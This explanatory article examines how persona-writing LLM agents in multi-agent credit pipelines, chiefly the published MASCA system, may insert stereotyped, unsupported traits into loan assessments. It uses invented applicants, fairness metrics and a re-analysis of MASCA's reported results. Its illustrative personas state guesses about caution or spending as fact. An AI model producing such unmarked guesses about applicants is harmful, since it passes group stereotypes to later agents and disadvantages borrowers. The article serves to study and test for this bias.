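# Stereotypes from persona and role prompts in AI financial assessment

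## Credit agents, persona prompts and role prompts

Some credit-assessment systems pass a loan application through several AI language models in turn. One model writes a persona, a short description of the applicant's character and money habits. Application forms often contain little about character, so a model instructed to describe it may rely on stereotypes about the applicant's sex, age, ethnicity or family. The models that assess the loan then receive that description along with the figures.

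In an invented example, a divorced 34-year-old woman with two children asks to borrow 6,000 euros over three years for a car. Her income is 2,400 euros a month, and she pays 480 euros a month on existing debts. One model copies these details from her application form into a standard layout. Another writes the persona, which includes the sentence "She is cautious with money, but her children's needs leave her finances stretched." A third computes ratios such as debt to income. Other models examine her credit history, the stability of her income, her debts and the lender's expected profit, and a final model weighs their reports and approves or refuses the loan. The form has no entry for caution or household spending, but every model after the persona writer receives that sentence as input.

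*MASCA* (Jajoo, Chitale and Aggarwal, 2025) presents a system that works in roughly this order. Other designs divide the work differently. *Learning to Fuse* (2026) presents a credit reviewer whose first stage filters the evidence, and *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes loan underwriting in which some models draft risk assessments and others check and merge the drafts.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The prompt is the text it receives, in this case instructions plus the application. When prompted for an applicant's spending habits, the model can produce a plausible account of them even if the application contains no such information. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, and this call-to-call noise complicates every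 test of such systems.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent as a system that observes and acts on an environment, often towards a goal, and adds that a system containing language models is not necessarily an agent. Writers on credit use the word more loosely, for a language model with one task and its own instructions, often working with other agents. They call a chain of agents a pipeline when later agents read what earlier ones wrote. The looser definition suits lending because a model that only writes a paragraph can still change the outcome.

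### Three practices called "persona"

Researchers apply the word "persona" to at least three things, which touch a loan decision in different ways.

The most familiar kind of role prompt gives the model a job. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) mentions judges, nurses and elementary-school tutors; a lender's version would be "You are a senior credit-risk analyst." The same role is used for every application, so its obvious effect is on how strict the model is overall. An agent told to act as a risk analyst may refuse more people than one told to act as a sales manager. A gap between groups appears only if the role also changes how the model weighs something that differs between them, such as years out of work.

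Researchers also give models a demographic identity, as in "You are a Hispanic woman", an example from *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025). They do this to simulate survey respondents or to find out which attitudes a model attaches to a group. A lender has no evident reason to give a credit agent such an identity, but the results bear on lending indirectly. If a model gives timid financial answers in the role of a 60-year-old woman, the same association might affect how it assesses an applicant who is a 60-year-old woman, though that needs a separate test. Job and identity instructions are both role prompts because they tell the model who it is.

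In the car-loan case, the model writes an applicant persona, which describes the borrower rather than the model itself. The persona differs for each applicant, and later agents receive it as evidence about that borrower, so it can influence the decision most directly. The practices can also be combined, since the agent that writes the persona usually has a job title of its own.

Surveys of persona research have no category that quite fits the applicant persona. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, divided the research into role-playing, where people assign a persona to the model, and personalization, where the model adapts to its user's persona. *The Pragmatic Persona* (2026) still uses that split. In a credit pipeline, however, the user is the lender, not the loan applicant. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) has a closer category, the "individualized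 persona", a digital profile that a system builds from a person's data and keeps updating. Such a profile typically serves the person it describes, whereas an applicant persona serves the lender. Findings about role prompts therefore do not automatically apply to applicant personas.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) assigned seven models 162 personas, including occupations, genders and sexual orientations, and asked them questions on topics from mathematics to personal values. They used 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant" as a control. On every model and dataset, the answers varied more across personas than across the rewordings, so the effect of a persona is not due to phrasing alone.

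Lutz and colleagues tested how the phrasing of persona prompts affects stereotyping in five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B. They compared prompts that had the model answer as a person ("You are a..."), answer about one ("Think of a...") or continue an interview. They also varied whether the prompt conveyed the group by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a phrase ("a Hispanic woman") or a label with a value ("a person of gender 'female'"). The models produced fewer stereotypes with the interview format and with surnames. A loan form most resembles the label with a value, which was not one of the better formats. But the models were writing self-descriptions and social-media biographies and answering opinion surveys, not assessing credit, so the finding justifies testing the layout of loan applications but not yet changing it.

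### Risk tolerance, risk capacity and repayment

In their published persona prompt, Jajoo and colleagues request the applicant's "risk tolerance", a concept from investment advice. Davies (2017), in *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, a brief for investment professionals, defines it as an investor's "stable, reasoned willingness to take risk in the long term". This excludes short-term impulses, such as an urge to sell when prices fall. Risk capacity, by contrast, is how much money the investor could lose and still meet future commitments. It depends on other wealth, future income and how easily the investor could cut or postpone spending.

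Davies separates willingness to take risk from capacity to take it with an imaginary client, Christy, who has a million dollars to invest for ten years. Her income will cover all her spending, and her insurance covers every accident. No loss could endanger her commitments, so her willingness alone determines how much risk suits her. Davies argues that capacity is a much tighter limit than willingness for most real investors.

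An adviser has to ask about risk tolerance because the portfolio should suit the client, who lives with its gains and losses. A lender puts up its own money and wants to know how likely the borrower is to repay, which depends partly on the borrower's financial capacity. *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision making* (2025) describes a system that checks whether the applicant can afford the new obligation, using the ratios of debt to income, loan to income and, for mortgages, loan to property value. The system also uses credit-bureau records and the applicant's history with the bank, but the listed inputs do not include temperament.

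A person can easily be high on one of the three quantities and low on another. A gambler without savings has a high tolerance for risk but little capacity for loss, while a wealthy person who fears losing money has the reverse. A low-paid tenant with no savings has very little capacity for loss but may have repaid every loan for twenty years.

Risk tolerance might help a lender predict repayment, because people who enjoy risk may take on more debt elsewhere or leave a steady job for a venture. That possibility is a reason to measure tolerance and check that it predicts default. Davies holds that a simple psychometric scale, essentially a short questionnaire, measures it well enough, and considers inferring a client's long-term tolerance from their actual behaviour one of the investment industry's bad habits. A model working from a loan form has no questionnaire and often little information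 about behaviour. It can supplement the form with a general association about people who resemble the applicant, which can introduce a stereotype.

### Facts, inferences and proxies

A stated fact is an entry in the record, such as the woman's income of 2,400 euros. Another is the entry in Jajoo and colleagues' example record for a checking account "smaller than 0 DM", which means an overdrawn balance in Deutsche Marks. A computed fact is calculated from such entries with a formula. For example, dividing the woman's existing debt payments of 480 euros by her income gives a debt-to-income ratio of 20 percent. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same form will get the same number.

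An unsupported inference is a statement about the applicant that is neither in the record nor computable from it, such as "She is cautious with money." The statement may be true, but a reckless woman could have submitted the same form. Harder cases start from a real entry and go beyond it. If the record shows an overdrawn account, "she spends impulsively" is still unsupported, because late wages or a dentist's bill could have left the same balance.

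When several agents read one such statement, their errors are no longer independent. "Shared-feature bias" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, for bias that enters through a field or description that several agents read and pushes their errors in the same direction. If three agents each mark the woman down for her "stretched" finances, the final agent receives three bad reports based on the same guess.

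Deleting her sex from the form would not fully prevent this. Sex is a protected characteristic, which means the law bars lenders from using it against an applicant, but permitted fields can act as proxies for it by carrying some of the same information. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models to predict sex from the other fields in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records, and found age and marital status the most useful predictors. The best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.65, so given one random woman and one random man, it would tell which was which about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The other fields therefore reveal a modest amount about sex, less than the paper's phrase "high fidelity" suggests.

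The paper's default-prediction models passed standard fairness checks. Navya and colleagues conclude that the checks miss hidden bias, but the results could also mean that the leaked information had little effect on who passed. A proxy can lead to unequal treatment, and finding out whether it does requires a test of outcomes.

### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

The most direct such test, called a matched-pair test, submits the same application twice and changes only the group signal, such as replacing "female" with "male" or one first name with another. Since the two copies are otherwise identical, any consistent difference in the decisions must come from the signal. The whole pipeline has to run separately for each copy, because reusing the first persona would hide the effect being tested. The test cannot detect bias that works through proxies, because they stay the same in both copies.

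Each pair ends in one of four ways. The system approves both copies, refuses both, approves only the male one or approves only the female one. McNemar's test ignores the pairs with two identical decisions and looks at the direction of the rest. If the signal makes no difference, a changed pair is as likely to favour the man as the woman, so the split should look like a run of coin tosses. With *b* changed pairs in one direction, *c* in the other and *n* = *b* + *c*, the exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven, for unequal *b* and *c*, is

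p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of *n*.

MedCalc's *McNemar test* gives an example with two medical tests on the same 85 patients. The McNemar test ignores the 66 patients whose two results agreed. Of the other 19, 15 were positive only on one test and 4 only on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.019. If these were loan applications, with 15 approved only in the male version and 4 only in the female version, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time.

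A split of 10 to 9 would give p = 1, even though just as many decisions would have changed. The test detects whether changes lean in one direction and does not measure general instability. Call-to-call noise flips decisions both ways, so it tends to hide a real lean rather than create a false one. Comparing identical copies with each other shows how many flips to expect from noise alone.

The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. Of the 85 pairs, 19 changed, 15 in one direction and four in the other, which is a difference of 11 approvals, or 13 percentage points. If the same 19 changes had occurred among 8,500 pairs, the p-value would be the same, but the difference would be about 0.13 percentage points.

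### Approval, accuracy and the four-fifths rule

An approval-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of applicants who get the loan. An accuracy gap is the difference in the share of decisions that are right, meaning loans to people who repay and refusals of people who would have defaulted. One gap can be large while the other is zero. Suppose a system assesses 100 men and 100 women, and 60 in each group would repay.

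| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 55 | 45 |
| Approved, would default | 15 | 5 |
| Refused, would repay | 5 | 15 |
| Refused, would default | 25 | 35 |
| **Approval rate** | **70%** | **50%** |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |

The system makes 20 mistakes in each group. Most of the mistakes with men are loans that aren't repaid, while most of those with women are refusals of people who would have repaid. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference. Equal approval rates can also hide a problem. If the system approved exactly the 60 men who would repay and 60 women picked at random, both groups would have a 60 percent approval rate, but accuracy would be 100 percent for men and about 52 percent for women.

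Navya and colleagues measured such differences in three standard ways. The disparate impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by the other's and is ideally 1; in the table it is 50 / 70, or 0.71. The demographic parity difference is the gap between approval rates, ideally zero and here 20 points. The equalized odds difference, also ideally zero, compares approval rates separately among people who would repay (92 percent of men against 75 percent of women) and among those who would default (38 against 13). A lender never observes whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Equalized odds and accuracy require that information, but approval rates and matched pairs do not.

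The four-fifths rule, from US hiring guidelines, treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The women's ratio of 0.71 would fall below that threshold. The US Justice Department has declared the guidelines unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree notes that Title VII, the employment statute behind them, would remain in force. Lending has its own law, so the rule is only a convenient, coarse benchmark for a credit system. If a lender approves 98 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the ratio is 0.82 and the system passes, although it refuses women ten times as often.

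## What one published credit system asks its agents to write

MASCA, the credit system that Jajoo and colleagues published in 2025, splits a loan decision among nine agents. The first version of their paper includes the agents' prompts in an appendix, so readers can compare what each agent must write with what the loan application contains. The later PDF omits the prompts.

### The nine agents

Three agents prepare the application. The Data Analyst formats and checks the data, the Contextualizer writes the applicant persona, and the Feature Engineer computes ratios. Four agents then assess the applicant in parallel. The Risk Modeler looks for warning signs in the credit history, the Income and Stability Analyst examines earnings and employment, the Debt Analyst examines the requested loan and any other debts, and the Reward Modeler estimates what the lender stands to gain. The Risk-Reward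 Optimizer weighs their reports against each other, and the Decision Orchestrator approves or refuses the loan.

Each of the four assessing agents returns some prose, a score and a list of recommendations. The prompts name the scores, such as "risk_score" and "loan_feasibility_score", but give no formula for them. The Risk Modeler's prompt includes an instruction to apply statistical techniques but no records of past borrowers to analyze.

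Several prompts also require information that a short loan form lacks. The Income and Stability Analyst should examine bonuses, bank statements and tax returns, and the Debt Analyst should work out the average interest rate on existing debts. Jajoo and colleagues ran their main experiments on the German Credit data, a set of old bank records that contains none of these. They tell the Contextualizer, the Feature Engineer and the Risk-Reward Optimizer not to make assumptions, but they give the four assessing agents no such warning. The agents could therefore start guessing at several points in the pipeline, of which the persona is the earliest.

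The paper also describes the agents' exchanges as a signalling game. In this model from economics, one party sends a signal about something it knows, and another party revises its beliefs and acts on them. In the paper's case study, the Contextualizer sends a signal about the applicant's employment to the Income and Stability Analyst. Suppose that 60 percent of applicants have stable employment and always send the signal "low variance", and that 30 percent of the others send it too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an applicant with this signal is unstable is

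(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.167

Approving a stable applicant earns 4 points and approving an unstable one loses 2. With a one-in-six chance that the applicant is unstable, approval earns about 3 points on average. Jajoo and colleagues conclude that the analyst should refuse, because refusal earns 5. But the 5 points apply only when the applicant is unstable. Refusal would be the better choice only if refusing a stable applicant earned more than 2.6 points, and the paper's table gives no value for that case.

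The game also assumes that signals come from the borrower. If the Contextualizer guesses something from the applicant's sex, the guess adds no information beyond the applicant's sex, so the analyst has no reason to revise its belief. But the game does not distinguish such a guess from a real signal.

### The persona prompt

Jajoo and colleagues instruct the Contextualizer to describe the applicant's "spending habits" and "risk tolerance", among other things. One of the three parts of its answer is a report with a summary profile, financial indicators, "behavioral insights", potential rewards and risk flags. Another explains how the agent built the persona and gives the source and reasoning behind each attribute.

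The third part is a number called "context_confidence_score", which rates how favourable the persona is. The prompt defines 1 as "the most positive background" and 0 as "a bad persona", although the score's name suggests a measure of how well the evidence supports the persona.

A lender's confidence in a description of an applicant can differ greatly from how favourable the description is. The lender can be very confident in an unfavourable description if the applicant has ten years of well-documented missed payments. If the applicant has just arrived in the country and has an almost empty file, no description, good or bad, merits much confidence. A later agent that receives "context_confidence_score: 0.2" could take it to mean either thin evidence or a bad applicant. The definition also doesn't limit "background" to finances, so a model could score family circumstances or origin under that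 heading.

The prompt ends with safeguards that tell the agent to justify every attribute from the available data and to avoid assumptions "beyond what is explicitly stated". If the model followed these instructions exactly, it would report that the record does not show the applicant's risk tolerance. The required explanation also lets an auditor check whether each source the agent cites supports the claim.

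But the instructions conflict whenever the record contains nothing about a trait that the Contextualizer must describe. The model can leave the trait out and disobey the first instruction, or guess and disobey the second. The output format has no entry for "unknown". Requiring a justification does not prevent guessing, since a model can cite a real field, such as an overdrawn account, to support a guess about spending. The paper does not report how often the Contextualizer followed the rule.

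### What the 20 fields contain

The original documentation, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), lists 20 fields for each of 1,000 borrowers. Seven concern the loan and the borrower's dealings with lenders: the loan's duration, purpose and amount, the borrower's credit history, the number of existing credits at the bank, instalment plans elsewhere, and any co-applicant or guarantor. Five cover money and property: checking account status, savings, the instalment as a percentage of disposable income, the most valuable property, and whether the borrower owns or rents a home. The other eight are age, a combined entry for sex and marital status, time in the present job, type of job, time at the present address, number of dependants, telephone ownership, and foreign worker status.

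None of the fields measures temperament. The table compares four things a persona might describe with the nearest entries in the data.

| Trait | Nearest fields | What the fields leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending habits | Checking account, savings, purpose of this loan | What the person buys, how regularly, and why the balance is high or low |
| Risk tolerance | A loan for "business"; a job category that includes the self-employed | Whether the person accepts possible losses willingly, reluctantly or at all |
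| Risk capacity | Savings, property, instalment as a share of income | Income in Deutsche Marks, rent, household costs, insurance |
| Past repayment | Credit history | Little: the field records delays and repayment on time |

Only past repayment has its own field in the data. The data support a partial estimate of risk capacity, but the model would have to infer spending habits and risk tolerance from its general associations. The job category that includes self-employed people also includes managers, officers and highly qualified employees, so a model that treats the category as evidence of a taste for risk would be attributing that trait to many salaried people.

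### An invented applicant

Suppose the record describes a 31-year-old skilled employee with the status "female : divorced/separated/married". She rents her home and has held her job for one to four years. Her checking account is overdrawn, her savings are below 100 DM, and she has repaid existing credits on time so far. She asks for 3,000 DM over 24 months to buy a used car. The persona below illustrates what a model could write from this record and is not output from MASCA.

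| Sentence in the persona | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She is 31, rents her home and works as a skilled employee." | Stated | Entries for age, housing and job |
| "She wants 3,000 DM over 24 months for a used car." | Stated | Entries for amount, duration and purpose |
| "Repayments will come to at least 125 DM a month." | Computed | 3,000 / 24, before interest |
| "Her years in the job divided by her age come to between 0.03 and 0.13." | Computed | 1 / 31 and 4 / 31 |
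| "Her account is overdrawn and she has less than 100 DM in savings." | Stated | Entries for checking account and savings |
| "She tends to spend what she earns and rarely plans ahead." | Unsupported | Late wages or a repair bill could leave the same balances |
| "She has repaid her existing credits on time." | Stated | Entry for credit history |
| "This reflects a responsible attitude to money." | Unsupported | A relative may have helped with the payments |
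| "Since her divorce she has been cautious about financial risk." | Unsupported | The status also covers married and separated women, and no field concerns caution |
| "Family responsibilities may limit her ability to save." | Unsupported | No field describes her family's costs |
| "context_confidence_score: 0.45" | Unsupported | The prompt has no formula for the score |

The sentences about planning ahead and a responsible attitude both start from real entries in the record but lead to opposite conclusions. Since the entries are compatible with either, the model's choice between them depends on something other than the record.

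The same exercise shows where a stereotype could enter. If the status were "male : divorced/separated", the stated and computed sentences would change only in their pronouns. The sentences about caution and family responsibilities would be the easiest to change, because no entry in the record supports them. "He is comfortable with moderate risk" would fit the record equally well. Testing would be needed to find out whether a particular model makes that switch. If it does, every agent that reads the persona receives the changed sentence.

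### Ratios that bring in age and dependants

The ratios that the Feature Engineer computes can still carry information about a protected characteristic. Jajoo and colleagues specify an "Employment Stability Index", which divides years of employment by age, so the older of two people with the same work record gets a lower value. After five years in a job, a 25-year-old gets 0.20 and a 50-year-old gets 0.10. The number of years in the job may well help to predict repayment, but the lender already has that number without dividing it by age.

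The index can also give higher scores to older people, because only they can have very long careers. Someone who joined a firm at 18 and stayed would score 0.28 at 25 and 0.69 at 58. A 45-year-old who returned to work three years ago after bringing up children would score only 0.07. A lender could test whether dividing by age improves the prediction by comparing the index with plain job tenure on past loans. The paper does not report such a comparison.

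The "Dependents Burden Ratio" divides the number of dependants by "income stability metrics", for which the prompt gives no formula. Dependants cost money, so a lender has reason to consider them when working out what an applicant can afford, but that calculation needs the amount of income, not its stability. Two parents with equally steady jobs and two children each would get the same burden even if one earned four times as much. Applicants without dependants would get zero at any income.

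The prompt gives formulas for seven ratios. An agent can compute only one of them from the German Credit data, the employment index, which uses age. Even that can only be a range, because the data record employment in bands. Debt-to-income and savings-to-income need an income figure, credit utilization needs a credit limit, and debt-to-asset needs the value of the assets. The formula for debt service coverage adds a percentage to an amount of money. If the Feature Engineer followed its instruction not to assume missing data, it would leave every ratio except the employment index blank.

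### Wrong labels in the data

Some of the labels in the German Credit data are also wrong. The records come from a bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. The statistician Ulrike Grömping worked out corrections in a 2019 report, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) gives a corrected description of the fields based on her work.

The original documentation defines code A92 in the combined field as a woman who is divorced, separated or married, but the bank also used it for single men. The corrected description therefore states that "sex cannot be recovered from the variable". The original label for A93, "male : single", must also be wrong, since single men are under A92. Widows are also hard to place, because the code table doesn't list them in any female category.

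According to the University of Hamburg's German description of the variables, *datei kredit sav variablenbeschreibung und umkodierungen*, the values of the categorical fields are points that reflect the judgement of experienced loan officers. Single men and married women may share a code simply because they received the same number of points.

Other numbers are also easy to misread. The instalment rate is a code for a band, but a model could take a value of 4 to mean 4 percent of disposable income. The number of dependants is also a code, with two possible values. The loan amounts come from an unknown transformation that preserved their order.

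*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, notes that the foreign-worker code is reversed. Taken at face value, the code would mean that fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers were German. The survey describes the error as harmless for numerical results, except in work that interprets the fields. That is reasonable for a conventional statistical model, which would perform the same if the two categories were called "blue" and "green".

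A language model, by contrast, reads the words. *flare german*, a version of the data for testing language models, includes the faulty code table in the text of each query. That table labels nearly every applicant as a foreign worker and some single men as divorced or married women. The Contextualizer could support a false sentence by citing an entry that does appear in the record, so its safeguard against assumptions depends on the labels being correct.

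According to the survey, experiments that extract sex from these data are "noisy at best", but researchers still run them. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a study of trade-offs between performance and fairness, combines the "male single" and "male divorced/separated" categories into a male group and the corresponding female categories into a female group.

The damage is smaller for a matched-pair test, which measures how a model responds to the word "female", so the sex of the real borrower in 1974 is irrelevant. But the labels make it difficult to change only the sex. The original codes include "male : married/widowed", and the nearest female label is "divorced/separated/married", so switching to it would also change the marital status. Editing the words by hand would avoid this.

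### Accuracy compared with approving everyone

Jajoo and colleagues tested MASCA on 200 of the German Credit records, mainly with GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones. The best version used both models and was right in 60 percent of cases. Of the applicants it approved, 65.48 percent repaid (its precision), and it approved 83.33 percent of all applicants who repaid (its recall).

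Only one set of whole numbers fits these three percentages. Of the 200 borrowers, 132 repaid and 68 did not. MASCA approved 168, of whom 110 repaid and 58 did not, and refused 32, of whom 22 had repaid and 10 had not. A rule that approved everyone would have been right for 132 of the 200, or 66 percent. It would also have had slightly higher precision, perfect recall and a higher F1 score, which combines the two (79.5 percent against MASCA's 73.33).

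The same arithmetic works for the other systems in the paper, but in most of the comparison rows the precision and recall figures are consistent with the accuracy only if they are swapped. The table below gives the reconstructed counts for some of the systems.

| System | Approved, of 200 | Of those, repaid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent doing every task | 59 | 38 (64%) | 42.5% |
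| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 65 | 44 (68%) | 45.5% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 106 | 63 (59%) | 44% |
| MASCA with GPT-4o | 112 | 73 (65%) | 51% |
| MASCA with o3-mini | 129 | 84 (65%) | 53.5% |
| MASCA with both | 168 | 110 (65%) | 60% |
| Approving everyone | 200 | 132 (66%) | 66% |

The corrected figures show that GPT-4o with a simple prompt approved only about a third of the applicants, although Jajoo and colleagues attribute an "over-approval bias" to it. They credit MASCA's higher accuracy to its division of labour, but a simpler explanation is that MASCA approved more people in a sample where two thirds repaid. The people it approved repaid at about the same rate as the whole sample.

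Accuracy is a poor measure for a lender because a bad loan usually costs more than a missed good one. The original documentation assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. By that measure, MASCA's mistakes cost 312, compared with 340 for approving everyone. But refusing 32 people at random would cost about 307 on average, and refusing all 200 would cost only 132. The data also includes only people the bank had approved for a loan, and a much higher share of those loans were bad than in the bank's real business.

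The system did better on a second dataset of 2,690 loans, where its accuracy was 66.67 percent. The published figures imply that about 81 percent of those borrowers repaid, so approving everyone would again have been more accurate. But of the applicants MASCA approved this time, 88 percent repaid, well above the overall rate. GPT-4o with a simple prompt reached almost 89 percent, though it approved fewer of the applicants who repaid.

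### The test with sex changed

To look for gender bias, Jajoo and colleagues ran MASCA on 115 male records in three forms. It got 75 cases right (65.22 percent) with the original sex, 67 (58.26 percent) with the sex changed to female, and 59 (51.30 percent) with the sex removed.

In the later version of the paper, they count 14 cases with different outcomes for the male and female copies, "solely due to gender". If these are all the changes, the eight lost correct answers mean that 11 decisions went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. McNemar's test then gives

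p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ = 0.057

so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly 6 percent of the time. This is suggestive but falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. The first version describes the 14 cases differently, which leaves some doubt about whether they are all the changes.

Even a smaller p-value would not show that MASCA treated women worse, because a decision can go from right to wrong when the system refuses a good customer or when it approves a bad one. In theory, the 14 changes could all have been refusals of the female copy or all approvals, and the paper does not report how many were of each kind. It does mention that approved loans had lower confidence scores in the female version, which hints at less favourable treatment, but it gives no figures.

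Random variation between calls may also have caused some of the changes. The paper reports no second run of the unchanged male records, so readers can't tell how many of the 14 decisions would have changed anyway. If rerunning identical records changed the decision in ten of 115 cases, for example, 14 changes would be unremarkable.

The run without sex is even harder to interpret. Jajoo and colleagues suggest that its low accuracy comes from other fields that correlate with sex, but those fields were also present in the male version, which had the highest accuracy. Deleting the combined field would have removed marital status as well, and a missing entry might make a model more likely to refuse an application. More refusals, whatever their cause, would tend to lower accuracy in a sample where most people repay. The result is a reason not to assume that deleting a field will improve fairness,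 but it isn't evidence of bias through proxies.

### The test with ethnicity added

The German Credit data have no field for ethnicity, so Jajoo and colleagues added one for their second test. Accuracy was 57.5 percent for applicants labeled African or Black and 52.5 percent for those labeled Asian. They compare both figures with a "ground truth" of 60 percent. Ground truth normally means the correct answers, but this figure matches MASCA's accuracy in the main experiment.

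They then describe 52.5 percent as the Asian approval rate, divide it by 60 percent, and call the result, 87.5 percent, close to the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But the rule compares approval rates, and both of these numbers are accuracies. A system with 52.5 percent accuracy on these records could have approved most of the applicants or fewer than half, so the Asian approval rate is unknown, and the ratio of approval rates might be above or below the threshold.

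For the Black applicants, the paper's recall of 75.76 percent and precision of 65.36 percent imply 153 approvals out of 200, of which 100 were good loans. MASCA approved 168 without an ethnicity label, so the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.91, which is above four fifths. The system approved 15 fewer people with the label than without it, and the share who repaid was almost exactly the same, yet Jajoo and colleagues read the Black applicants' figures as a sign of "approval bias despite higher risk".

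Those 15 approvals are hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions changed in each direction. If only 15 decisions changed, all to refusals, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If 65 changed, 40 to refusals and 25 to approvals, the p-value would be about 0.08. A comparison with a white label would also have been useful, since adding any ethnicity might make the system stricter.

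Neither test isolates the persona's effect. Changing the sex or ethnicity could have affected the decision through the Contextualizer's description or through any other agent that saw the label. Jajoo and colleagues also tried two simpler designs, one with all the agents on a single level (46 percent accuracy) and one with two levels (53.77 percent), but these changed the arrangement of the whole system. They report no run that removes only the persona.

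## Why a guess in the persona reaches every later agent

Information theory limits how much a persona could help a lender, and simple probability calculations show how a wrong guess can do more damage when several agents rely on it. Experiments with groups of models give some idea of how bias spreads, though none used an applicant persona.

### What a persona can add to the record

Suppose a model writes the persona from the application and nothing else. Let Y stand for whether the applicant would repay, X for the record and P for the persona. Two applicants with identical records would get the same kind of persona even if one would repay and the other would default. The persona therefore depends on Y only through the record, which makes the three a Markov chain:

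Y → X → P

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about all such chains. Here it gives

I(Y; P) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the persona cannot contain more information about whether this applicant will repay than the record does. Writing it may lose information but cannot create any.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the theorem to derive a result about errors when agents pass messages to each other. Applied to loans, the result means that the best possible decision from the record is at least as accurate as the best possible decision from the persona. This is because someone with the record could generate a persona in the same way, apply any rule for deciding loans from it, and make mistakes equally often.

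If the later agents read both the record and the persona, the persona tells them nothing more about the applicant than the record does (I(Y; P | X) = 0). *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses this condition to define reports that add no evidence, whichever agent writes them and however it words them. If the later agents read only the persona, they may do worse, since its writer may have left out something important. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports accuracy losses of up to 40 points in pipelines whose later stages see only the previous stage's output.

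The persona can, however, add the model's generalizations about people. The inequality compares the best possible readers, who already know how each kind of record relates to repayment. A real assessor may have less of this knowledge than the model that wrote the persona. For example, a small model might not interpret a checking account "smaller than 0 DM" as overdrawn, and a persona in plain words would help it. But that help comes from explaining the entry, which doesn't require describing the applicant's character. If the same model writes the persona and assesses the loan, the assessor already has the same generalizations.

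Tran and Kiela also allow that readers that lose track of long or noisy material may do better with a well-organized summary. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for their bound to apply in practice: both systems get the same total amount of reasoning, and the single agent's reasoning doesn't deteriorate over longer inputs. A form with 20 fields is too short for input length to be much of a problem, but a file with years of bank statements might not be.

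To test the theory, Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. They gave each design the same reasoning budget and used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left too little room for useful reasoning. The questions covered general knowledge, not loan applications, but the result gives no reason to expect that merely splitting a short task among agents will improve performance.

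### How little a group average says about one person

A general belief about a group can be true on average and still be a poor guide to one member. Suppose that two groups differ in average risk tolerance by 0.3 standard deviations. This number is only an illustration, not an estimate for any real groups. If tolerance follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the probability that a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower one is

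Φ(0.3 / √2) = 0.58

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 0.50. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variance in risk tolerance that group membership explains is

0.3² / (0.3² + 4) = 0.022

or about 2 percent. The other 98 percent is variation within the groups. Learning someone's group provides about 0.016 bits of information about their risk tolerance, roughly a sixtieth of what the result of a coin toss provides about the coin.

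A persona usually states a belief as fact, as in "She is cautious with money." If "cautious" meant below the median of the two groups combined, a model that wrote it for every member of the lower group would be right about 56 percent of them. For the other 44 percent, later agents would receive a false description with nothing to mark it as a guess.

The connection with repayment is even weaker. If risk tolerance had a correlation of 0.2 with default, which is again only an illustration, the group difference in tolerance would explain less than 0.1 percent of the variance in default. A lender that believed tolerance mattered would learn far more from a short questionnaire of the kind Davies recommends, because it measures the applicant instead of the group.

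### Four agents with the same error

Suppose an applicant's finances merit a score 3 points above the cut-off for approval. A stereotype in the persona lowers her score by 6 points with every agent that reads it, so her expected score is 3 points below the cut-off. Each agent's score also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single agent will refuse her with probability Φ(0.3), or 62 percent. Without the stereotype, it would refuse her 38 percent of the time.

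If four agents score her and their errors are independent, averaging the scores halves the standard deviation of the error, from 10 points to 5, but leaves the whole 6-point penalty in place. The probability of refusal rises to Φ(0.6), or 73 percent, with the stereotype and falls to 27 percent without it.

| Agents averaged | Noise in the average | Refused with the stereotype | Refused without it |
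|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | 5 points | 73% | 27% |
| 16 | 2.5 points | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 1 point | 99.9% | 0.1% |

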